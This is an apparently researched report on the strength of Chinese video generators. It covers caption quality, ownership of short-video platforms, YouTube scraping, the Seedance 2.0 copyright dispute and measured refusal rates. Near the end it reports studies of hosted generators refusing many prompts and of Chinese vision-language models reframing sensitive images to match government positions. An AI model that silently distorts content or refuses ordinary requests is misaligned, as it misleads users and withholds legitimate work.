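| Panda-70M | 70 million | 73.4 | 30.9 | 64.9 |
| Same raw videos, with new cuts and captions | 48 million | 77.6 | 46.7 | 71.4 |
| Filtered with hand-set limits | 37 million | 77.0 | 45.5 | 70.7 |
| Filtered with the learned score | 36 million | 78.2 | 45.0 | 71.6 |
| Unfiltered, with quality labels | 48 million | 78.2 | 58.7 | 74.3 |
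| Filtered with the learned score, with quality labels | 36 million | 78.5 | 59.2 | 74.6 |

New cuts and captions raised the total by 6.5 points, although the number of clips fell by almost a third. Filtering then added only 0.2 points, and filtering with hand-set limits made the model slightly worse. Quality labels added another three points. During training, they indicate how sharp, attractive and lively each clip is, so a user can later ask for the highest level of each. With labels, the network can learn from a mediocre clip without imitating its faults, which may be why filtering made so little difference.

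The gains were largest for prompts that described people doing things. The score for human actions rose from 24% with Panda-70M to 52% with the new cuts and captions, and adding filtering and labels raised it to 81%. All these models learned from the same underlying collection of videos.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of long captions. The team expanded VBench's short prompts to resemble its training captions. If it also gave the expanded prompts to the model trained on Panda-70M, that model had to follow long descriptions after training on captions of about 13 words. The team also changed the cuts and the captions together, so the experiment can't show which helped more. The generator made only two-second clips at 256 by 256 pixels, where a lack of variety in the footage may be harder to notice.

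The experiment also doesn't show that quantity is unimportant. Every model trained on 140 million samples in total, which meant about two passes through Panda-70M or almost four through the filtered set. A larger model with a longer training run would repeat the same clips many more times and might gain more from new ones. Wang and colleagues considered 36 million clips too few for a generator with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and Alibaba's larger Wan model has 14 billion.

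Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Alphabet*, isolated the effect of captions with artificial videos of coloured letters moving across a black background. The team, from Meta and Purdue University, knew the exact colour, size, speed and path of every letter, so it could control the mistakes it added to the captions. Its generator had 800 million parameters and normally trained on 150,000 videos. With faulty captions, the generator could need two to four times as much computing power to reach the same error as with correct ones. Wrong details did more damage than missing details.

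Later fine-tuning on a small set of correctly captioned videos recovered at most 55% of the lost picture accuracy when the original captions were moderately bad. The researchers also tried guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence while the model makes a clip. It made clips follow the prompt more closely but couldn't make up for bad captions in training.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the mix of subjects while keeping the total amount of data the same. A model trained only on videos of single letters got the colour right 98% of the time in such videos, but only 31% of the time in videos with two letters. A model trained only on three-letter videos got the colour right in just 38% of single-letter ones. A model trained on an equal mix matched or beat the specialised models, even on the kind of video they were trained on. The same was true for a mix of two-, four-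 and eight-second clips.

Letters on a black background are much simpler than people in a street, so the exact numbers may not apply to commercial generators, but the direction of the results is still relevant. A platform's billion clips of similar scenes might be less useful than a smaller, more varied collection, and good captions could save a company a large amount of computing power.

Better captions come mainly from AI models that can describe video, and Chinese companies had no obvious advantage over Google in building these. In early 2025, Alibaba compared its captioning model with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten measures. It found its own model better at events, camera angles, camera movement, style and colour, and Gemini better at actions, scenes, types of object, counting and reading text. Both companies have since released newer models. If captions limit video generators as much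 as Zheng and colleagues argue, the American strength in language models that the Financial Times described should have helped American video generators too.

ByteDance's own results are another way to test the footage explanation. On the company's benchmark, Team Seedance scored the previous model, Seedance 1.5, at 2.39 out of five for motion in text-to-video, below Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. Seedance 2.0, released about two months later, scored 1.36 points higher. The average gain across all six measures was 0.86 points.

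ByteDance owned Douyin and TikTok when it made both models, so that alone can't explain why one was behind Google in motion and the next was far ahead. ByteDance may have used more of its users' videos for Seedance 2.0, or prepared them better. It may equally have gained from a larger network, more computing power or better preference tuning.

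## Does owning a short-video platform explain the lead?

Owning a short-video platform probably helps a company build a good video generator, but it explains little of a Chinese lead over the United States. Google, the American company that owns YouTube, has confirmed training on its own users' videos more clearly than any other company has. In May 2026, one of the two best generators came from Alibaba, which has no short-video app on the scale of Douyin or TikTok.

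### What a platform can offer

The Financial Times argued that competitors would struggle to copy ByteDance and Kuaishou's training advantage because video "cannot easily be scraped at scale". Xie Siyuan, an investor at Shanghai Yijing Capital, expressed a similar view in Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba Token Hub Is Behind Mysterious New AI Video Model HappyHorse*. Xie said that the leading generators had become alike in their basic abilities, but that companies with huge stores of video and plenty of computing power, such as ByteDance and Kuaishou, still had a relative edge. The article was about HappyHorse, which had just overtaken both companies' models.

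The argument combines several advantages that a company can have separately, and one is footage. Kuaishou reported in August that its app averaged 797.3 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026. People film things that no studio would bother with, like a child learning to skate or a cook dropping an egg, and a generator has to learn many such ordinary movements. The platform's owner also has the original uploads, whereas a copy saved from TikTok or Douyin usually carries a watermark that a developer has to crop out. Even so, a developer would discard a large share of these clips.

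Kuaishou has also spent years labelling its clips. *Kuaipedia* (2022) describes a collection of more than 200 million "knowledge videos" arranged like an encyclopedia, with over 25 million items and 2.5 million aspects. An item might be a breed of dog, and an aspect might be how to groom it. About 100 million of the videos can be linked to a particular item and aspect. Annotators checked some of the top videos and judged 82.8% relevant to both. A developer who wanted more clips of people grooming dogs could use these labels to find them. But a topic label doesn't describe how the brush moves or where the camera is, so Kuaishou would still need to write a detailed training caption for each clip.

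Records of what people watch are less useful for training a video generator than they sound, because they show what holds people's attention, not how things move. The signals that Kuaishou collects include whether someone likes a video, stops watching it or follows its author, according to *KuaiRand* (2022). At that time more than 300 million people used the app every day for an average of 128.1 minutes, or about 640 million hours of viewing a day. But some videos that hold attention very well, such as a joke told straight to the camera, can teach a generator almost nothing about movement.

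User reactions can still help sort good clips from bad. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes a test of moderation software for which Kuaishou's researchers looked for harmful videos among clips that more than 30 users had reported or that had a dislike rate above 50%. They took acceptable videos from a reviewed queue of high-quality clips with a dislike rate below 0.1%. Thirty annotators then checked the selections. Kuaishou could filter Kling's training footage in a similar way, but Alibaba sorted its clips for Wan without such signals.

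The users who try out a new generator may be more useful than the viewing records. Someone who makes four clips from the same request in an editing app and keeps one has made the kind of choice that preference tuning needs. ByteDance owns such an app, CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly mobile users (*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*). *Why is China's Video AI Industry So Good?* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) describes a "data flywheel" in which Chinese companies test and improve their models inside their own apps.

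The dates don't fit a simple version of this argument for Seedance 2.0. Team Seedance's identifier for the model ends in 260128, which looks like the date 28 January 2026. Limited testing began on 7 February. If ByteDance kept that version, public feedback on Seedance 2.0 came too late to shape it, although feedback on earlier Seedance models could have.

Seedance 2.5 is a better test, because ByteDance released it after almost six months of heavy use of its predecessor, Seedance 2.0. In November, Arena's voters rated it four points lower than Seedance 2.0. Arena compares short clips, so the rating doesn't reflect the new model's ability to make longer ones, but it gives no evidence that having more users quickly leads to better clips.

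Kling supports this explanation better. According to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, it had more than 100 million users by June 2026, about 67% more than at the end of 2025. Kling 4.0 was also much better than Kling 3.0 in image-to-video. But these are users of the generator itself, and any start-up with a popular generator can collect the same kind of feedback. Owning a short-video app makes it easier to find those users, but there are other ways to get them.

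### Whose clips did the companies use?

CNBC reported in 2025 that Google trains Veo 3 and its Gemini models on videos from YouTube, which it owns, and that creators can't opt out, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*. Google confirmed this but said it used only a subset of the videos and honoured specific agreements with creators, according to Thubron's *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI*. YouTube has more than 20 billion videos, so even 1% would be more than 200 million.

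There is no direct evidence that ByteDance or Kuaishou trained its video generators on clips from its own apps. Their technical papers don't name Douyin, TikTok or Kuaishou's app as a source of footage. ByteDance also didn't reveal Seedance 2.0's training data when Disney complained about the model, as Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance vows to curb AI video tool after Disney copyright complaint* noted. Kuaishou's encyclopedia and moderation projects show that its researchers can work with the app's clips, so Kling's team probably could too, though the projects don't show that it did.

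The closest thing to direct evidence came from Pan Tianhong (known online as Tim), founder of the Chinese media company Media Storm. In February, he gave Seedance 2.0 a single photo, and the model recreated his voice and office and generated a view of him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. Pan concluded that ByteDance had trained the model extensively on his company's videos, according to ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026).

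Pan was probably right about that. A photo contains no sound, so the voice had to come from somewhere else. A model might produce a similar voice by chance, but it is much less likely to match both the voice and the office that way. ByteDance could have taken the footage from Douyin, from Bilibili or from an existing collection. Pan posted the demonstration on Bilibili, a video site that neither ByteDance nor Kuaishou owns, and popular creators often publish the same video on several sites. In ByteDance's first response, an employee told creators only that users could no longer supply material showing real people as their main reference. The employee did not say what the model had been trained on.

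These apps' terms of service couldn't settle the question either. A broad licence from users would show only that a company was allowed to train on their clips, not that it had done so. Limits on moving user data between countries might prevent a team in China from using TikTok clips posted in Europe or the United States. ByteDance would still have Douyin, but its advantage would then come from a largely Chinese library, and TikTok, the Financial Times's example, would contribute little.

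Kuaishou agreed in July 2026 to sell investors a stake in Kling. *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (Kuaishou, 2026) lists six grounds for the price, including Kling's revenue, the quality of its models, the prospects of the market and the valuations of comparable companies. Access to the clips on Kuaishou's app is not among them. Companies write such announcements for shareholders and regulators, and Kuaishou, which expected to keep about 68% of Kling, could go on supplying footage without saying so. Still, the omission is odd if Kuaishou's managers think the app's footage makes Kling hard to copy.

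### Do platform owners do better?

If owning a short-video platform explains the lead, companies that own one should do better than similar companies that don't. The table shows each company's highest rank on Arena's leaderboards on three dates in 2026. A dash means the company had no model in the top ten.

| Company | Short-video platform | Text-to-video, 12 May | Text-to-video, 9–15 November | Image-to-video, 1 December |
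|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube Shorts | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| ByteDance | Douyin, TikTok | 1st | 6th | Joint 3rd |
| Kuaishou | Kuaishou | 19th (old model) | 30th (old model) | 2nd |
| Meta | Reels | – | 9th or 10th | – |
| Tencent | WeChat Channels | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | None of similar size | 2nd | 8th | In the top ten |
| SpaceXAI | None, but owns the social network X | 8th | 5th | 11th |
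| MiniMax | None | – | – | Joint 3rd |
| Skywork | None | – | 9th or 10th | In the top ten |
| Black Forest Labs | None | – | 4th | 12th |
| Shengshu | None | – | – | – |

Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou fit the explanation, if Kuaishou is judged by its current models. Meta fits it badly. It owns Reels, the short-video feed on Instagram and Facebook, yet its Muse Video only just made the top ten in November. Tencent fits even worse. It runs a short-video feed inside WeChat, China's main messaging app, but had no model in any of the three top tens. However, it invested in Kling in July through two companies it controls.

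MiniMax, Skywork and Black Forest Labs all reached a top ten without owning a short-video platform. Shengshu's Vidu model ranked above Kling 3.0 on Arena's image-to-video board in March, though Shengshu's row in the table looks weak. These companies must have licensed, commissioned or downloaded their training footage, or got it from a partner that owns a platform.

Artificial Analysis's voters produced a similar mixture. The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video* lists a text-to-video top ten compiled after MiniMax H3 was released. Google was first, and Chinese companies had the other nine places. Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou had four entries between them, Alibaba had four, and MiniMax and Skywork had one each. No Meta model made the list.

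Alibaba is the hardest company to classify. Its shopping site Taobao is full of sellers' product videos, and it owns Youku, a streaming service for television series and films. In describing its Wan models, Alibaba refers to internal copyrighted sources, which could include material from either. HappyHorse's success therefore counts against the claim that the footage has to come from an app like Douyin, but it doesn't prove that a company can do without footage of its own.

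SGGP, summarising a South China Morning Post report, credited China's short-video industry as a whole, which produces a great deal of footage and creates demand for AI clips, so companies can sell a model early, hear complaints and update it quickly. A start-up like MiniMax could benefit without owning an app. But this argument is about the Chinese market, and it drops the Financial Times's point that rivals can't copy the advantage of owning a platform. It also doesn't help explain how a German start-up came fourth.

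Eleven companies are too few to isolate the effect of owning a platform, and they aren't a fair sample. Most of the six without a platform are in the table because they did well, and it omits many start-ups that never came near the top. Five of those six had a top-ten model in November or December, as did four of the five platform owners, but across the whole industry platform owners probably do succeed more often. They are also among the richest technology companies in the world, with more chips and engineers than almost any start-up, and the table doesn't show how much of their success comes from those advantages rather than from footage. Alibaba, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which are also rich but have no short-video app, ranked second, fourth and eighth in May.

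A more basic problem is that both countries have video platforms, so owning one doesn't easily explain a gap between them. Google led Arena's text-to-video board in December 2025, trailed ByteDance in May 2026, and led again in June. It owned YouTube the whole time, so having that library can't explain the changes. ByteDance may have made better use of its footage in the spring, or faced fewer limits on what it could use, but those would be different explanations from ownership.

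### Can rivals scrape the footage instead?

Companies without a platform have already copied a great deal of video from platforms owned by others. Runway, an American start-up, kept a spreadsheet of training material for its Gen-3 model that listed pirated films and thousands of YouTube videos, according to *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* by 404 Media, which obtained the spreadsheet in 2024. Thousands of videos is a small number in this field, so the leak is better evidence that developers wanted particular YouTube channels than that anyone could copy the whole site.

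Nvidia, the chip company, collected video on a much larger scale. 404 Media reported that the company had scraped YouTube and other platforms for its Cosmos video model. The leaked documents described collecting "a human lifetime" of video per day, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) reported that the phrase later appeared in a lawsuit. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is about 700,000 hours, or some 500 million five-second clips, every day. Most would fail a developer's filters, but a few weeks at that rate would still produce an enormous collection.

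Alex Reisner of The Atlantic did the widest search, examining more than a dozen training collections in 2025 and finding at least 15 million YouTube videos in them, according to a reprinted article on the journalism site iMEdD. Research collections from YouTube used to be far smaller. One from 2016 has 10,000 clips, according to *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025). Panda-70M has about 70 million clips, cut from 3.8 million YouTube videos. At the same rate, 15 million videos would give roughly 280 million clips. That is enough to train a serious model, though Alibaba started with billions of videos and images.

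A video's presence in a collection doesn't prove that a company trained on it, because developers can leave some videos out. The Atlantic gave this warning in a note reproduced in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025). Reisner's evidence that companies used the collections comes from their research papers and from interviews with developers, according to the passage quoted in No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*.

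Companies with their own short-video platforms have also sought videos from YouTube, which complicates the platform explanation. Reisner's list of companies that downloaded YouTube videos includes ByteDance, Meta, Tencent and Snap, which all have short-video feeds, as well as Runway, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Kuaishou's researchers also used YouTube videos to build Koala-36M, which has the same raw videos as Panda-70M. These cases may reveal little about commercial models, because a public collection is convenient for research that a company wants to publish.

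Outsiders can collect footage and some of the public's reactions from Chinese apps too. For *Short-video Propagation Influence Rating* (2025), researchers crawled videos on 535 trending topics from Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and two other Chinese platforms, along with comments and the numbers of views, likes and shares. An academic project is far smaller than a training run for a commercial generator, and outsiders can't see how long each person watched.

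Collecting the videos takes some effort. Many of the large collections contain only links and time stamps, so each company has to download the videos itself, and YouTube tries to block mass downloads. According to The Next Web (2026), three YouTube creators who sued Nvidia allege that it got round the blocks by using virtual machines and constantly changing network addresses, so that the downloads didn't appear to come from one visitor. A start-up could do the same, but it would have to pay for storage and bandwidth and keep up with YouTube's defences.

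Permission is the larger obstacle, because YouTube's terms forbid such downloading. Since December 2024 creators have been able to let outside companies train on their videos, but the setting is off by default, according to Creator Handbook's *Tool reveals how many YouTube videos are used in AI training data*. The creators behind the Nvidia case have also sued Snap, Apple, Meta and ByteDance, accusing the last two of scraping YouTube for the older models Make-a-Video and MagicVideo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, ByteDance Hit With YouTubers’ AI Copyright Scraping Suits* (2025). Apple has responded that the videos were publicly accessible, according to the OECD's *Apple Sued for Using YouTube Videos to Train AI Models Without Permission* (2026).

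The Financial Times was therefore right that video is harder to collect than text, but the obstacles are cost and legal risk, and several companies have accepted both. A platform owner can get footage more cheaply and has a stronger claim to be allowed to use it. That advantage will grow if the courts side with the creators, and Google has it at least as much as ByteDance does.

### Staff who change companies

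HappyHorse suggests that a company can also catch up with a rival by hiring its staff. On 10 April, before Alibaba confirmed that the model was its own, Yicai Global (2026) reported from unnamed sources that HappyHorse might be Alibaba's and that the team's leader was Zhang Di, a former vice-president of Kuaishou. Zhang had worked on Kling there.

Later accounts fit this report. Longport's *More Cards After HappyHorse?* says the team came from the Future Living Lab, a unit of Alibaba's shopping business under the executive Zheng Bo. An article on the investment site Futu says that Zhang returned to Alibaba in November 2025 to head that lab and reported to Zheng. Neither site is a strong source, but Yicai's sources were right about the owner while many investors were still guessing, so they were probably right about Zhang too.

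Zhang couldn't take Kuaishou's video library to Alibaba, but an experienced leader can bring knowledge of how to caption clips, when to raise the resolution, and which faults matter enough to correct in preference tuning. Five months after Zhang's return, HappyHorse ranked above Kling 3.0 on Artificial Analysis, which is some evidence that good methods can make up for the lack of a short-video app.

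But five months is a short time to build a leading generator from nothing. Alibaba had been making its Wan models since at least early 2025, and the lab may have begun work before Zhang arrived. These accounts don't show how much of HappyHorse's success was due to him, to colleagues already at Alibaba or to the company's computing power.

Kling's investors evidently worried about losing key staff. According to Kuaishou's July filing, the investors don't have to pay until those staff have signed agreements not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. Kuaishou also set aside up to 15% of the new Kling company for staff share schemes, partly to retain employees. When the Chinese outlet LatePost first reported the plan to spin off Kling, the stated purpose was to raise money for computing power and talent, according to CnTechPost's *Kuaishou plans to spin off Kling AI in $2 billion funding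 round* (2026).

Staff moving between companies could help explain why several Chinese companies had models in the image-to-video top ten by December, since methods spread when people change jobs. It explains less well why Chinese generators passed Google's in the spring. Zhang moved from one Chinese company to another, and neither was ByteDance, whose Seedance 2.0 led Arena's board in May.

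## How much is due to looser rules on copyright and content?

Looser rules probably made some Chinese video generators easier to use in early 2026, but they explain little of the rankings, because models rarely lose votes for refusing a request. Training on films and series without permission could have made the clips better. Nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped, and American developers have used copyrighted material too.

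### Better training or fewer refusals?

Some experts in the Financial Times article thought that Chinese companies had used copyrighted material more aggressively, and developers and creators found the Chinese tools less restrictive. These are separate advantages. Training on copyrighted films can improve everything a model generates, whereas a lenient content filter makes the tool more useful without improving the model.

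Films have planned camera movement, controlled lighting and clear dialogue, which most phone clips lack. A developer wouldn't need many films. If half of a two-hour film remained after it was cut into five-second clips and filtered, it would yield 720 clips. At that rate, about 700 films would supply the 500,000 clips that *Conditional Residual Prediction* used for fine-tuning.

Training on those films might also help a model make a better clip of someone hanging up laundry, and voters would reward it for that. Their votes don't show whether such a gain came from the films, better captions or a larger network. Recognisable characters are a better clue to the training data, and The Next Web noted that companies find it harder to hide what a video model trained on than what a chatbot trained on. But a model that makes a convincing Darth Vader could have learned the character from trailers or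 fan videos instead of the films.

A content filter blocks some of a model's clips without changing the model itself. Blocked clips can matter more to a studio with a deadline than a small difference in picture quality. But a refused prompt probably produces no vote on Arena, so a tool can rank first even if its strict filter frustrates customers.

Strict rules could lose a model votes if its system changes requests instead of refusing them, as some do. *ICAT* (2026), a test of whether video generators can predict accidents, notes that Google's service rewrote every prompt for Veo 3.1 and that the researchers couldn't turn this off. The rewriting may have had nothing to do with safety. But if a system turned Spider-Man into an unnamed acrobat, voters would see two finished clips and would probably prefer the one with Spider-Man.

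This could be what Ben Chiang of Director AI meant when he said that stricter controls often made American clips less realistic. The newspaper gave no example, so it is hard to tell. Arena could check by comparing win rates on prompts that name characters or celebrities with win rates on other prompts, but its overall ratings combine both.

### The dispute over Seedance 2.0

The dispute began with clips that users posted within days of the Chinese launch. On 11 February 2026 the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which he had made from a two-line prompt. It had 1.7 million views when TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* appeared. Other users made a lightsaber duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool and a 15-second version of *Lord of the Rings*. Asia Financial's *ByteDance Vows Changes Amid Hollywood Anger Over AI Video Model*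 describes a clip in which the rapper Ye and his former wife Kim Kardashian sing in Mandarin.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, had accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale". Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on 13 February. Disney's lawyer, David Singer, called Seedance a "virtual smash-and-grab" of the company's property, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters*. Disney objected to the use of its characters in training and to the clips Seedance generated. Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters over the following days.

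The actors' union SAG-AFTRA complained instead that Seedance used members' faces and voices without their consent. Even if a studio licenses a character, the actor who played it may not have agreed. Japan opened an investigation into clips of anime characters.

ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". The European Commission's help desk (2026) noted that the company did not explain what it would change. The MPA rejected the suggestion that users were to blame. In a cease-and-desist letter of 20 February, it argued that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works and then released it without guardrails, according to a report on ArcaMax. The letter was the first of its kind that the MPA had sent to a major AI company, and it gave ByteDance until 27 February to set out its measures in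 writing, Axios reported in *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 outside China in mid-March, as a consumer app and a business API. It paused the release while its lawyers dealt with the complaints and its engineers built safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, which relied on reporting by The Information. Businesses that already had access could distribute their clips only within China. By the time the Financial Times published its article, paying users in China had complained that the new filters rejected harmless prompts much more often than before, which was much the same complaint Chiang had made about American tools.

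The pause was short. The Next Web (2026) described an international rollout on 31 March, with an invisible watermark and labels in C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from. Testers could still generate characters that strongly resembled real people or protected figures. ByteDance then added Seedance to its editing app CapCut for paying users in many countries, including the United States. The CapCut version blocked uploaded pictures of real faces or copyrighted characters, but according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, it was unclear whether the safeguards covered clips made through other companies' services.

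On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for ByteDance's video and image generators. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) reports that it covers models in TikTok, CapCut and the AI video and image site Dreamina, as well as TikTok's American joint venture. In February the MPA's chairman, Charles Rivkin, had accused ByteDance of operating without meaningful safeguards, but he now credited it with "meaningful guardrails". Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026) reports that the association also praised the protections in Seedance 2.5.

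Neither side published the memorandum's details, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. In their statements, Rivkin and ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, discussed guardrails and future cooperation but not training data or payment. As of December, the memorandum still appeared to be the latest public step. It eased the dispute over what Seedance lets people make, but the studios' claim that ByteDance trained on their films remains unresolved.

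The MPA's praise is good evidence that ByteDance tightened its rules, since the association had reason to keep complaining if the company hadn't. An August report by the film-industry site Deadline, summarised in WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, cited research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood characters. The summary omits the number of attempts and the researchers' names, so it adds little to the MPA's judgement.

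### Who has more to fear from the courts?

In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, the Chinese maker of Hailuo, in California. In May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case and found the studios' claims clearly plausible at that stage. Lidgett (2026) reported the ruling in *AI Firms Can't Shake Disney, WB's Copyright Suit*, nine days after the Financial Times article. The ruling means only that the studios could win if they prove their allegations. MiniMax still released its H3 model that summer and published the weights.

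The same three studios are suing Midjourney, an American company best known for its image generator. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that on 23 November a federal judge in California was inclined to let them argue that Midjourney had encouraged its users to make infringing images. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company has responded by demanding that the studios disclose their internal use of AI. American companies also face the YouTube creators' lawsuits over video training data.

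Hollywood reacted to OpenAI's Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, much as it did to Seedance five months later. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all let users generate copyrighted characters when they first released image or video models, according to Asia Society. An American developer could therefore start with loose rules and tighten them after a backlash, as ByteDance did. But Disney then licensed its characters for Sora, the first major company to do so, and invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. Disney has also taken action against Google.

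The better argument for a Chinese advantage is that US copyright judgments are harder to enforce against Chinese companies. The copyright lawyer Andres Guadamuz pointed out in February that ByteDance no longer had a known presence in the United States. He argued that it could ignore a lawsuit, and the studios would have to enforce the judgment somewhere ByteDance has assets. Chinese courts have been unwilling to enforce American copyright claims, and their penalties tend to be small. If so, training on the same film carries less financial risk for ByteDance than for Google.

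That risk matters less if a company wants to sell abroad. ByteDance delayed a product launch within weeks of the first letters, without any judgment against it, and later sold Seedance to American CapCut users. This suggests that the studios had some power over what the tool could show because ByteDance wanted foreign customers. They have less power over training, because outsiders find it harder to detect that a film was used and ByteDance can't easily remove it from a finished model.

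Weak copyright enforcement in China could also make protected video cheaper to collect. Asia Society made this argument, citing the US Trade Representative's 2025 report on intellectual property, which describes widespread online piracy in China. But Asia Society added that the report doesn't establish what any particular model was trained on. It also doubted that infringement alone could explain the difference in quality, because Google has YouTube, OpenAI has its own history of misusing copyrighted work, and both have plenty of computing power. A leaked spreadsheet from Runway, a US company, also listed pirated films.

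### Which generators refuse more?

Chiang's complaint about refusals by American tools is a user's account, as are similar remarks from unnamed developers and creators. He didn't say which tools he meant or how often they refused. Researchers have measured refusals by American video generators several times, but few comparisons include Chinese ones.

*ICAT* provides the most precise figures. The researchers collected 909 cases of physical danger and tried to get eight clips for each from Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. They used Veo between 12 and 27 May 2026, when the Financial Times published its article. Google's service refused 156 of 7,428 requests and OpenAI's refused 5,266 of 12,538, although OpenAI's count includes repeated attempts at the same case. The researchers had to reword the prompts in more neutral language for 214 cases.

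The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked four generators for hateful or extremist videos (Ynetnews, *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*). For NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested Sora 2 with false news claims (*OpenAI’s Sora*, 2025). *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) gives the share of basic test prompts that produced an unsafe clip from Chinese and American generators.

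| Test | Requests | American generators | Chinese generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ICAT* | Physical dangers | Refused: Sora 2 Pro 42.0%, Veo 3.1 2.1% | No refusal rate |
| Anti-Defamation League, reported by Ynetnews | 50 hateful or extremist prompts | Refused: Sora 2 60%, Sora 1 0% | Not tested |
| Rubinson and Chomnalez | 20 false claims | Made the clip: Sora 2 80% | Not tested |
| *Between Safe Boundaries*, average of six categories | Sexual, violent and disturbing content, and public figures | Unsafe clips: Veo 3.1 40.5%, Sora 2 22.3% | Unsafe clips: Seedance 41.0%, Kling's first version 39.7% |

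Sora produced unsafe clips less often than the other models, except when asked for false news. Veo, Seedance and Kling produced them at almost the same rate. These results count against a simple division between strict American tools and loose Chinese ones, but they don't measure refusals, since a model can also fail to generate what someone asked for. The Kling version tested dates from 2024, and it is unclear which version of Seedance was used.

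These results suggest that how strict American video generators seemed to a user depended heavily on the tool. A Sora user could reasonably complain of constant refusals, but that complaint is hard to square with Veo's refusal rate of 2.1%, at least for scenes of physical danger. Google may be much stricter about celebrities or children, and the user on its developer forum who complained about the audio filter had a different problem.

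The *ICAT* figures also show that refusals have little effect on Arena's ratings. On 12 May Sora 2 Pro was four points behind Google's best model, although OpenAI refused *ICAT*'s requests 20 times as often as Google did. If Arena counted refusals as losses and its visitors asked for similar things, refusals would put Veo about 7 points behind an equally good model that refused nothing, and Sora about 156 points behind. Most of Arena's visitors presumably ask for safer subjects, so the real effect would be smaller, but such a small gap is what one would expect if refused prompts produce no votes.

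American companies also have different rules on depicting real people. The Tow Center at Columbia University asked six image and video generators for pictures of 15 well-known people at a protest. It reported in Columbia Journalism Review that xAI's Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, and Sora was highly restricted. Permissive rules alone don't seem to be enough to win votes on Arena. Grok led the image-to-video board in March, but in May it trailed Sora and several versions of Veo in text-to-video.

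Chinese companies are not all equally lax, either. MiniMax's Hailuo did much better than Seedance in the University of Hong Kong's safety test, which also covered copyright. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a national difference in rules. It is also a little surprising, because Hollywood studios were suing MiniMax at the time, though the lawsuit may have made the company more careful.

Open weights give some users more freedom. *VMDT* (2025) tested four open video generators and found that none had a built-in filter or could refuse a prompt. In *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), two commercial generators did better on safety than three open ones, which the researchers attributed to the companies' guardrails. Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open models, including Wan 2.2 and MiniMax H3, so creators who want no filter at all are likely to use a Chinese one. But most customers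 used Kling, Seedance and HappyHorse through company-run services, which the companies can filter.

A proper comparison would send the same harmless and borderline prompts to the current hosted models from both countries and count the refusals. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) reports refusal rates from a similar test on still images, covering superheroes, cartoon and game characters, company logos and celebrities. Some prompts name the subject and others only describe it, which matters because a filter that looks for the word "Spider-Man" may miss a description of his costume. The same test on Veo, Seedance and Kling would show whether Chiang's experience was typical.

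### What Chinese tools block

Chinese companies have to filter political content that American companies usually allow. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and rules on online content from 2020, which penalise companies that don't filter such content. Sensitive subjects include Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and criticism of the Communist Party's leaders. A documentary maker recreating the 1989 protests may therefore find a Chinese tool much stricter than an American one.

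Researchers have measured this filtering mainly in language models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, blocked 55 of 200 such prompts before they reached the model. However, ten of the 19 models treated criticism of China much like any other political subject.

Some filtering is harder to notice because the model answers but changes the content. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials of nine models that describe pictures. Newer Chinese models refused less often than older ones, but more often described sensitive images in line with the government's position. The effect depended strongly on whether the prompt was in Chinese. The study didn't test video generators, but one could similarly make a protest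 look like a festival.

None of these figures is a refusal rate for Seedance or Kling, but they show that the newspaper's description of "looser restrictions" isn't true of Chinese tools in general. It is more accurate for a company that makes cartoons and short dramas, such as Chiang's, than for someone who makes political films.

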